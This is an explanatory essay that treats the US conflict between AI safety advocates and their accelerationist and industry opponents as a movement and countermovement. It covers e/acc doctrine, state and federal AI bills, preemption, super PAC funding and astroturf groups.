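# AI safety and its accelerationist opponents as movement and countermovement

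## The two sides and what they fight over

Since 2023 two coalitions in the United States have fought over whether government should regulate the most capable artificial intelligence systems and, if so, which government. One side, AI safety advocacy, consists of organized efforts to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI through research, public argument and law. The opposition includes everyone who organizes against the laws these advocates want, including investors, AI companies, trade associations and, since 2025, the White House. Some of its members are accelerationists, who believe that companies should develop AI as fast as possible with few legal restraints. Many others do not hold this view and object to a given bill because of what it would cost them. Sociologists use the word countermovement for a movement that makes claims contrary to those of an earlier one. AI safety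 advocates were organizing years before the opposition existed, so it appears to be a countermovement, but the order alone does not show that it formed in reaction to them.

### What the advocates fear and what they ask for

The central worry is the alignment problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the challenge of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, without unintended or harmful results, and notes that it currently has no solution. Slightly wrong goals are a nuisance in a chatbot, but they might be impossible to correct in a system that can outthink its makers and act without supervision. Many advocates believe the result could be human extinction. They also worry that people could use such systems to make weapons or attack computer networks.

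O'Neill and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of computer scientists in which 38% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as extinction at 10% or more, while about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A person can consistently hold both views, expecting things to go well but still finding a one-in-ten chance of disaster intolerable. The figures are guesses about something that has never happened, and they show how widespread the fear is without establishing how well founded it is.

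The movement began outside politics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to these risks in 2005, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay broadly sympathetic to the accelerationists. Its ideas spread among the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and became important backers of the cause. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) describes how the wider research community organized. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter for safe and beneficial AI that over 8,000 people signed, and another at Asilomar, California, in 2017 produced a list of principles. Belfield worked at a Cambridge center on existential risk, so he was partly writing about his own colleagues. He credited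 the community's successes to a coherent shared culture and to the scarcity of AI talent, which gave researchers leverage over their employers. Much of this activism was persuasion among experts, and Belfield warned that the issue might become more politicized.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it.

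Research nonprofits, campaign groups and philanthropic funders still make up most of the movement, but some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) side with it on particular bills. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helps fund Public First, a group that backs candidates who favor stricter oversight. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, and a rule it can meet cheaply may be expensive for a rival. The New Atlantis records a similar suspicion that OpenAI and the other large laboratories court government to shape the rules in their own favor. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is critical of both camps, adds that effective altruists often call for AI development to slow down while still pushing it forward.

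Voters' anger about AI in 2026 is partly separate from this dispute. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) connects it with data center construction, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes that backlash more to electric bills than to abstract fears. Someone who votes against a data center may help elect a candidate AI safety groups like, even if that voter has no view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

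Most of the laws that advocates seek fall well short of a pause. A typical example is Utah's HB 286, which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed in 2026. It would have applied to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Legislators use this count as a stand-in for capability, and the threshold excludes small firms and universities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the heaviest duties would have fallen on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If their chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it, they would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the Utah Senate.

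Advocates also want outside audits to check whether developers keep to their plans, and liability rules that would let injured people claim damages from developers. Such demands have spread beyond AI safety groups. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal from Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These measures vary considerably in how much they constrain developers. A developer can publish a plan and carry on much as before, but a power to halt deployment gives the government the final decision.

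### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is the online form of accelerationism. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos and a few other pseudonymous writers announced it in May 2022. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a play on effective altruism. In a Twitter audio conversation, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit".

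His co-founder bayeslord remembered a more serious motive. Early in 2022 the two had discussed a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the fragility of civilization, which bayeslord took to recommend worldwide surveillance and world government, though he said he was paraphrasing loosely. At the same time, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor, seemed to bayeslord to be building political power. The founders shared these memories a year later with a friendly audience, and they are poor evidence of why other people joined. But they suggest that Verdon and bayeslord already thought of AI safety as an adversary with growing influence, and the announcement came ten months before the pause letter.

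Accelerationists have always opposed more than AI safety. The New Atlantis attributes e/acc's popularity, including among technologists who do not work on AI, to a wider frustration with public criticism of the tech industry. On his blog, the investor Joe Lonsdale describes e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to both the "doomer" movement and degrowth, the view that rich economies should shrink their consumption.

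The e/acc doctrine starts from physics. Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and bayeslord posted its main statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on July 10, 2022. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. Living things are good at this, and intelligence helps them find more resources, so Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe favors futures with more life and more intelligence. They treat companies and states as larger organisms that compete in the same way. On this view, capitalism is also a form of intelligence, since it moves resources toward the organizations most useful to civilization. They have no particular loyalty to biology, and Verdon expects that minds will have to leave it behind to reach the stars.

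Their argument against regulation borrows a result from population genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the version they use, the average fitness $\bar{w}$ of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} \propto \mathrm{Var}(w)$$

Selection can't improve a group whose members are all alike. Verdon and bayeslord apply this to firms and technologies, arguing that heavy regulation makes them more alike and so slows improvement. They add that regulators can never have enough information to steer such a complex system, and that top-down control fails badly when the people in charge are corrupt.

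The analogy is weak in places. Fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success, and a technology can spread fast while doing harm. A process can also be natural without anyone having a reason to speed it up. One reader replied under the post with the example of a doctor who leaves a patient's cancer untreated because the "will of the universe", a phrase from the *Notes*, is that her nutrients should return to the soil.

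The dispute over law depends more on what happens after a failure. Selection improves a population by discarding what does not work, which requires survivors. Verdon conceded in the Twitter conversation that more variance brings more potential downside as well as upside. AI safety advocates think one possible downside is a mistake that leaves nobody to learn from it, and much of the philosophical quarrel is over whether they are right. If they are, trial and error is a bad method for this technology. Otherwise, delay gives up large gains for nothing.

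Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for growth in the same conversation without appealing to thermodynamics. He said that the main trouble since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that politics without growth turns into a fight over fixed shares. He made a longer case in a manifesto of October 2023. O'Neill and colleagues, who want rich economies to stop pursuing growth, give a hostile summary of the e/acc position: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organize a technological society, human wants are infinite, and intelligence and energy use should drive each other upward without limit. They are most troubled by the faith in markets.

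Not all accelerationists dismiss safety work. According to The New Atlantis, bayeslord called alignment research valuable "reliability engineering" and said he wanted only "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### How American law and political money work

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the states have legislated instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That total includes AI bills of every kind, and far fewer concern catastrophic risk.

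Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal one, while a floor allows stricter rules but not weaker ones. Congress can also bar state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have come close to that, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from a budget bill.

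Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are most of what AI safety advocates seek from the states. In November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, meaning a minimum standard that states could exceed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, wants one standard for all fifty states and argues that inconsistent rules weigh most on smaller businesses. A floor would leave much of that inconsistency in place.

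Executive orders instruct federal officials and cannot repeal state laws, so they affect states only indirectly. In Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, Donald Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband program. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The task force therefore has to persuade judges, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may sway a legislature before any court rules.

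Blocking a law in Congress is much easier than passing one. A bill needs both chambers and normally the president's signature, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past debate. Lau and colleagues count a Democratic majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections, which is too small for the party to pass an ordinary AI bill alone. The difficulty of passing laws helps the opposition when it wants to stop a federal safety law, and helps AI safety advocates when they want to stop preemption.

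Outsiders can see some forms of spending more fully than others. Organizations that lobby Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The reports give a rounded total of the money, the lobbyists' names, the issues or bills, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Filers do not have to say which side they took or how much of the total went to any one bill, so a company that reports lobbying on AI may have wanted a stricter law, a weaker one or a tax break for its data centers. Lobbying in state capitals falls under the states' own rules.

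A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Certain nonprofits can run advertisements about political issues, generally without naming their donors. If such a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the filing shows the nonprofit's name but often not the original donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC network against strict AI regulation that launched in August 2025, has such a nonprofit arm, according to HR NEWS, which also reports a transparency problem on the pro-regulation side.

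### Timeline

- May 2022: Beff Jezos announces effective accelerationism on Twitter.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws.
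- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a California law on safety plans and incident reports.
- December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- November 2026: Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate.

Did the opposition arise because AI safety was winning? Effective accelerationism predates the pause letter and all of these bills, but the super PAC and the executive order came after advocates had begun to get bills through legislatures.

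## What a countermovement is, and when one forms

Dates alone are not enough to answer that question, since a group can appear after a movement for unrelated reasons. Sociologists took up this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, as opposition to the reform movements of the previous decades grew stronger. In a 1996 article, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg drew together much of this research and named three conditions under which countermovements tend to form.

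### Rival definitions

Early definitions were loose. According to Vidomus (2011), in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech review of the field, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald described a countermovement in 1977 as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that opposes a movement. By that definition, a countermovement can exist without anyone organizing. Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, also used a broad definition but distinguished preferences that people act on from "latent" ones that they only hold. His example was abortion, where long-established opposing beliefs turned into an active countermovement in response to the other side's successes. Something similar could be true of AI, where an investor may have disliked regulation for decades but organized only when a particular bill began to advance.

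Under three later definitions, a countermovement is more than a set of opinions. In 1980, Tahi Mottl defined it as a protest movement that makes a conscious, collective and organized attempt to halt or reverse a social change advocated by an earlier movement. Clarence Lo objected in 1982 that countermovements often promote changes of their own, and defined one as a movement that mobilizes against another movement. Meyer and Staggenborg required only that a countermovement make claims contrary to those of the original movement.

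Lo thought Mottl's definition too broad because it would include environmentalists who campaign against air pollution. Suppose the residents of a factory town organize against smog. Like Mottl's countermovements, they want to halt or reverse a social change. But Mottl also required an earlier movement in favor of that change, and factory owners who just build factories are not a movement. Suppose, then, that a club of local boosters has campaigned for years to attract industry, and that the residents have never heard of it. The residents now meet Mottl's definition of a countermovement. They don't meet Lo's, because they haven't mobilized against the boosters. They do meet Meyer and Staggenborg's, because their claims contradict the boosters' claims, regardless of what prompted them.

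This disagreement can reverse the roles in the AI dispute. People who want to pause AI development are trying to halt a social change, so an accelerationist could use half of Mottl's definition to call AI safety the countermovement. That argument fails under the other two definitions unless the accelerationist can point to an earlier movement for building advanced AI, as distinct from an industry and a research field. Mottl's wording also fits accelerationists badly, because a federal law barring states from regulating AI would be a large change in the law.

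Meyer and Staggenborg's definition lets a researcher identify a countermovement by its public demands and ask separately why it formed. Lo's definition requires the researcher to know first whom the group mobilized against, which is already part of the explanation. But calling the opposition a countermovement in Meyer and Staggenborg's sense does not show why it formed. For conflicts that have lasted long enough, they preferred the term "opposing movements", because which side came first no longer explains much.

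Some writers have tried to distinguish movements from countermovements by social position. Mottl held that movements challenge groups above them on the social scale and that countermovements resist challenges from below, and most later authors agreed that countermovements tend to have better connections to elites. AI safety fits this badly, since philanthropic funders and at least one leading AI company pay for part of its work. Position can also change during a conflict. Vidomus describes a study by Regina Werum and Bill Winders which found that, in the US fight over gay rights from 1974 to 1999, supporters moved into mainstream political institutions while opponents came to rely more on local referendums.

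Companies that defend their own business may not be a movement at all. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *counter-movement* allows for both spontaneous public feeling and fronts for interest groups. Zald compared the campaign for nuclear power to an established pressure group with one or two leading trade associations. It had far more technical expertise than its opponents, but he found it hard to imagine its members marching on Washington. He still analyzed it as one side of a movement conflict. *Movimentos e contramovimentos sociais* (Silva and Pereira, 2020) argues that scholars have concentrated on progressive and subordinate groups and neglected how dominant ones mobilize. Excluding rich participants by definition would repeat that mistake, but counting every trade association as a movement would leave the word with little meaning.

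### The three conditions

Countermovements appear most often when the first movement shows clear signs of success. The signs Vidomus lists are getting issues onto the public agenda, attracting press attention and influencing legislation, all of which fall well short of final victory. Even a bill that a governor vetoes may be enough to alarm opponents, because the next one could pass.

Meyer and Staggenborg's second condition is that the movement's goals threaten the interests of some group. Any such threat produces some opposition, but more when people connect the issue with family, prosperity or freedom than when it is narrow, such as the protection of one stretch of forest. Almost every movement threatens somebody's interests, so this condition is easy to meet. It becomes informative when one can show that the people threatened were the ones who organized the opposition.

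The remaining condition is the availability of allies. Elites who feel threatened may conclude that backing a countermovement could reverse the course of events. But a wealthy company could then count as both a threatened interest and an ally, so a single fact would satisfy two conditions. For AI, it is safer to count companies and investors as interests and to reserve "allies" for public officials who can block, veto or override a law.

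Zald had already described how a movement stirs up its opponents. It raises the probability that they will lose something unless they act. It also gives them specific proposals to fight, where before they may have had no activity available that seemed likely to achieve anything. He referred to an "implicit risk-reward analysis", and although he wrote no formula, the idea fits into one. A group has reason to organize if

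$$L\,(p_0 - p_1) > c$$

where $L$ is what the group would lose if the movement won, $p_0$ is the chance of that loss if the group does nothing, $p_1$ is the chance if it organizes, and $c$ is the cost of organizing. Threatened interests make $L$ large. The movement's success raises $p_0$, and powerful allies lower $p_1$.

The inequality also explains why a crushing victory would deter opposition, as Zald and Bert Useem claimed in 1987. If the movement's victory can't be reversed, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are both close to one, and organizing gains opponents almost nothing. The same is true if the movement is hopeless, because both are then close to zero. Opposition should therefore be strongest when the movement is winning but opponents can still stop it. Vidomus notes that crushing victories are rare, and AI safety advocates have not won one.

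This model describes one decision maker, but a movement has many. Each member benefits from the others' efforts whether or not he contributes, which makes large groups hard to organize. A small group of large companies has less of this problem. The model also explains little about people who join because they enjoy it, and Verdon's recollection that he and his friends set out to "troll" effective altruists suggests that some did.

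Money and a real threat make a countermovement more likely but don't guarantee one. Meyer and Staggenborg gave the example of restrictions on smoking in public places in the United States. The tobacco industry tried to foster a countermovement, but even many smokers supported the restrictions. Citizen opposition stayed weak and scattered, and the issue was effectively closed. A well-funded campaign against AI laws could also fail to find a following.

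How broadly a movement defines its enemies affects how many people feel threatened. Vidomus describes a study by Jocelyn Crowley of the American movement against domestic violence, which had wide public support. When the movement extended its idea of a potential abuser to all men in divorce proceedings, it gave fathers' rights groups a grievance to mobilize around, and they tried to narrow the definition again. AI bills that apply only above a computing threshold, as Utah's did, define their targets narrowly. Even if the bill doesn't change, opponents can widen the threatened group by persuading small startups that they will be next.

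### What makes a conflict last

Meyer and Staggenborg expected conflicts between movements and countermovements to arise and persist more often where authority is divided, particularly in federal states such as the United States, Canada and Germany. In these states, different levels of government can compete with one another, and a side that loses at one level can try another. The losing side has fewer such options in a unitary state such as France or Italy.

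Samuel Peleg disputed this in 2000 with a case from Israel, where authority is unified. Gush Emunim, which promoted Jewish settlement in the occupied territories, and Peace Now, which opposed it, still sustained a long conflict. Peleg concluded that a society's division over basic values matters far more than divisions within the state. Vidomus cautions that the Israeli setting is unusual and that the two sides were evenly matched. The United States has both a federal system and deep political divisions, so a lasting conflict over AI there would fit either explanation. A federal law that firmly barred the states from regulating AI might help decide between them. If the conflict then faded, that would favor Meyer and Staggenborg's explanation, and if it stayed just as intense, that would favor Peleg's.

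Meyer and Staggenborg proposed that opposition is more likely to become a sustained countermovement if it can present the issue as a clash of larger values. A complaint about the cost of filing safety reports gives people who will never file one no reason to care, but the claim that regulation endangers prosperity or freedom can recruit people far from the industry. Effective accelerationism offers claims this broad, so it may be useful to companies whose own objections are much more modest.

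Critical events, such as a court ruling, a vote or a disaster, change what each side can hope for or must fear. A defeat often mobilizes the loser, but an event can also mobilize both sides. In *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, Laschever and Meyer (2021) compared 26 gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups and found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns. They also found that the side with steadier revenue sustained its growth longer, whereas earlier theory had assumed that opposing movements were roughly symmetrical. A test of the AI case therefore has to separate what triggers organizing from the money that sustains it.

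Each side's moves also change the other's opportunities. Zald compared the two to nations at war, one stronger at sea and the other on land, and observed that a victory on one battlefield shifts the fighting to another. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationally, for instance, opponents turned to fighting federal funding for it. He admitted that the comparison has limits, because movements are loose collections of groups, they may use only persuasion, and the state can act as a referee. A victory can also help the losing side, since a visible opponent gives a movement a reason to raise money and keeps its supporters from drifting away. Tina Fetner found, however, that this benefit was limited to the issues under attack and did not extend to the rest of the movement's agenda.

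Groups also have to adapt to the rules of the arena where the conflict is decided, and Meyer and Staggenborg expected the two sides' tactics to converge when one side dominates and one arena matters more than the others. They also thought activists abandon an arena once it is so favorable that more effort there would be wasted. Peleg replied that neither side can safely leave. Vidomus considers this reply unfair because Meyer and Staggenborg had in mind cases where allies in power have adopted the cause as their own, and neither of the movements Peleg wrote about had such allies.

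### How closely the sides respond to each other

Zald and Useem called the relationship between movement and countermovement a "loosely coupled tango". The opponents may change, they may fight in separate places without meeting, and a countermovement may form long after the movement it opposes. This is probably realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory fits opposition that appears a month after a movement's success as well as opposition that takes ten years. A claim about any particular case therefore needs a time limit. For the fast-moving conflict over AI, allowing a year or two between a success and the response seems generous.

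Meyer and Staggenborg treated the coupling between a movement and its countermovement as measurable. Coupling is tight when one side's actions largely determine the other's agenda, tactics and choice of arena. In a 2008 study of the abortion conflict, they found that whichever side is dominant at a given moment sets the terms of the dispute. During long stretches without major victories or critical events, each side developed its demands more independently. Some of what AI safety advocates and accelerationists do may therefore have little to do with the other side, even if their conflict is real.

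James Jasper and Jane Poulsen examined what happens to a movement after opposition to it forms. They were challenging Charles Tilly's model, in which a movement suffers early losses because the state represses it, and succeeds only once it has gathered more resources. Jasper and Poulsen thought this model fit movements like early organized labor. They proposed that many later movements, which target companies or universities, make early gains and then meet growing resistance.

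Jasper and Poulsen drew their evidence from three campaigns against animal experiments. The protesters had similar resources and tactics each time, and the state hardly intervened. They stopped the experiments completely in the first campaign but found it steadily harder afterwards, and some institutions continued theirs. Jasper and Poulsen explained this by two features of the targets. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that exist before a campaign, such as experiments on popular species or an earlier scandal. Blunders are bad responses to criticism, such as arrogance in front of the press or a refusal to take responsibility. As the targets organized, they shared information, coordinated their responses and helped each other hide vulnerabilities and avoid blunders.

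Three campaigns are a small sample, and a movement might also win less over time because it takes the easy cases first. But if the pattern holds for AI, we would expect safety advocates to have won some victories while companies were unprepared, and to find comparable bills harder to pass later, even with more money and staff.

### The trouble with political opportunity

Much of Meyer and Staggenborg's account relies on the idea of political opportunity, meaning features of the political setting that make organizing more or less likely to succeed. Jeff Goodwin and Jasper charged that theorists use this idea to explain too much. They argued that almost anything in a movement's surroundings can pass for an opportunity, which leaves little room for what activists choose to do, and that the resulting explanations are mechanical and don't fit many movements.

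Meyer had already conceded part of this in a 1996 essay with William Gamson, where they warned that the concept of political opportunity could turn into a "sponge" that absorbs everything around a movement (quoted in Meyer and Minkoff 2004). Meyer and Minkoff then tested several definitions of the concept and found that the results depended on which one they used. Goldstone (2004) proposed replacing the checklist of opportunities with a map of a movement's relations to everyone around it, including countermovements.

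A political opening can also help the side that theorists did not expect it to help. *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert 2014) collects studies of five Muslim-majority countries. Uprisings had ousted authoritarian presidents in three of them, Indonesia in 1998 and Egypt and Tunisia shortly before the book appeared. Liberalization gave Islamist groups more room than it gave their opponents, and did not automatically advance women's interests. Derichs and Fennert also point out that women's movements have always been both proactive and reactive, since they pursue their own goals while responding to discrimination. Peleg, drawing on his Israeli case, went further and rejected any fixed division into movement and countermovement, because each side can demand change at one moment and react at the next.

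The main danger for a study of AI politics is circular reasoning. Once an opposition exists, a researcher can nearly always find an official who liked it and cite his support as the political opportunity that explains it. A study can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would count as an ally or a success, then checking whether either was present before the opposition grew.

### The argument about AI

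Applying the theory to the American conflict gives an argument with four premises. This argument assumes that the opposition is enough of a movement for the theory to apply.

1. **Success.** AI safety advocates had visible successes before the opposition built its main organizations. These could be bills that passed a legislative chamber, official endorsements of their concerns or sustained press attention. The premise is false if the opposition's main groups already had their staff and budgets when the advocates had achieved none of these.
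2. **Threat.** The laws that advocates sought threatened the money, freedom of action or values of particular groups, and those groups did most of the organizing against them. The premise is false if the groups with most to lose stayed out or supported the laws, while most of the organizing came from people with little at stake. One developer that supports a bill binding itself is a complication and does not refute the premise.
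3. **Allies.** Officials with the power to block, veto or override such laws were willing to help before the opposition grew to its full size. The premise is false if it reached that size while those officials were refusing to help, and won them over only later.
4. **Causation.** The advocates' success led the opposition to organize, and without it the opposition would have been much smaller or would have formed much later. The premise is false if opponents organized just as heavily where advocates had made no progress, or if founding documents and donors' records show that they were mainly reacting to something else, such as copyright suits or taxes.

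If all four premises hold, the opposition is a countermovement that AI safety's gains helped create. If only the fourth fails, the opposition may still be a countermovement by Meyer and Staggenborg's definition, since its claims would be contrary to those of an earlier movement, but AI safety's gains would not explain why it formed.

The premise about causation is the hardest to test, because the release of ChatGPT could have produced both sides' growth. It made the risks of AI vivid to the public and politicians, and it made AI companies far more valuable, so their owners had more to protect. In that case, advocates would have gained ground before opponents organized, but would not have caused them to organize. If the advocates' success did cause opponents to organize, opposition should jump after safety bills advance and concentrate on the legislatures considering them. If the industry's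 growth was the cause, spending should follow company valuations and product releases, and it should address taxes, energy and copyright as readily as safety.

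## Who opposes AI safety laws: a movement, a lobby or a coalition

Whether AI safety's gains caused the opposition depends partly on who the opponents are. A venture capitalist, a volunteer programmer and a libertarian economist can all want the same bill to fail, but only some of their reasons have to do with AI safety.

### The groups and their reasons

The effective accelerationists oppose AI safety laws on principle. In the founding *Notes*, Beff and bayeslord wrote that letting the market find uses for a new technology is "much better than fear-mongering", and closed with replies to "AGI alarmists". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.) Their followers may care less about doctrine. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, one commenter described most of them as apolitical people who like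 new technology and see a ban on AI much as they would a ban on penicillin. Another thought many were more interested in AI as humanity's successor. These are two people's impressions, from a forum where AI safety has many supporters.

Venture capital firms give more practical reasons. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants government to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. In its recommendations for a national AI action plan, the firm pointed out that the law forbids people to hurt someone with a computer, but "there's no law dictating how to build a computer". The analogy is selective, because American law requires manufacturers to get approval for a new aircraft or medicine before they sell it. AI safety advocates think the most capable models should need approval too, because punishment is useless if the harm is irreversible.

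The firm also speaks for startups, which it calls Little Tech. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* warns of laws that "simply burden innovation, making it harder for Little Tech to compete", and a16z's *Preemption, Explained* adds that startups lack the money and lawyers to follow different rules in every state. This objection is weak against a bill like Utah's HB 286, which spared small firms, but stronger against state bills without such an exemption. The firm shares the startups' interest because it has billions of dollars invested in them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

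Large developers such as Meta and Google, and trade associations such as CCIA, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, mostly ask for uniform rules. Some executives have gone further than their companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a main donor to the Leading the Future network. But OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to the network and had given it no money, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. A spokesman for the network told the Los Angeles Times that it wanted a national framework "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers".

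Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and change. They can't recall a model or supervise what strangers do with it, so a law that holds the original developer responsible for later misuse threatens them more than it threatens a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly wrote to California legislators in August 2024 with concerns about SB 1047. None of them is an accelerationist organization, and Mozilla has often asked for stricter rules on technology companies.

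Free-market policy institutes such as the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance had settled their position before AI safety became a political issue. Adam Thierer, now at R Street, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that government should deal with harms as they appear. That principle is a reason to oppose most AI safety bills, whether or not one thinks AI could cause human extinction.

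Investors and Trump administration officials who put competition with China first argue that anything that slows American companies helps Chinese ones. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, said that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped enact the state's AI law, wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China", according to Common Dreams.

Fear of China can also justify regulation, such as strict controls on exports of advanced chips. The opposition's own publicity is inconsistent on China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a campaign by Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, that offered influencers scripts about the danger of Chinese progress. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found other apparently sponsored posts that defended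 selling Nvidia's chips to China.

### Applying the tests

In 1992 the sociologist Mario Diani defined a social movement as a network of informal ties among people, groups or organizations that share a collective identity and take part in a political or cultural conflict. An interest group is an organization that tries to influence policy on behalf of its members or funders, usually through paid staff. A front group, which critics call astroturf, claims to speak for ordinary citizens while a sponsor funds and directs it. These categories overlap, since a movement in Diani's sense can include companies and hire consultants. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether people take part without pay, whether they share an identity, how much the work depends on a few donors, and whether it would continue without them.

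Effective accelerationism looks like a movement by these tests. It began with pseudonymous people posting online, its followers adopted the e/acc label as their own, and it was three years old when Leading the Future launched. But posting takes little effort, so a large Twitter following is weak evidence that anyone will call a legislator. Open-source developers also look like a movement, since many write code unpaid and think of themselves as a community. That community formed around free software decades before anyone proposed an AI safety law, so it didn't arise in response to AI safety, though a bill could explain why some of its members began lobbying.

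Leading the Future depends on very few people. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026) traced its $125 million to Brockman, his wife Anna, a16z and the firm's two founders. In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network carried on, and *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) reports that it finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. This is weak evidence that the network could survive losing a major donor, because the remaining money came from the same small group.

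Build American AI comes closest to a front group. It advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar a name. The people on the list appear to be real, but their commitment is doubtful. Some advertisements said "Congress must act now" or asked viewers to support a national standard, so a person who wanted stricter regulation could easily have signed. Transformer compares the list to Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto gave politicians the impression that there was a "crypto voter", and they found a constituency harder to dismiss than a few executives.

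The group's director, Nathan Leamer, had earlier run the Digital First Project, which called itself a nonprofit. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that it was not a separate legal entity. Leamer said it was a project of American Resolve, a nonprofit set up by a vice president of the political consultancy Targeted Victory. American Resolve paid Targeted Victory about 75% of what it spent in 2022 and 86% in 2023. It also gave $20,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, where Leamer sat on the board. Congressional committees and the White House quoted Leamer as the head of an organization that existed largely in name, though none of this shows that his opinions were insincere.

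There is also evidence of fake enthusiasm online. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links Leading the Future to accounts that posted crude jokes about its opponents. One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed to incorporate, and switched to posting about AI around the time the group began campaigning in public. It quarreled with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI skeptic who had started posting about AI on the same day. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a connection by itself.

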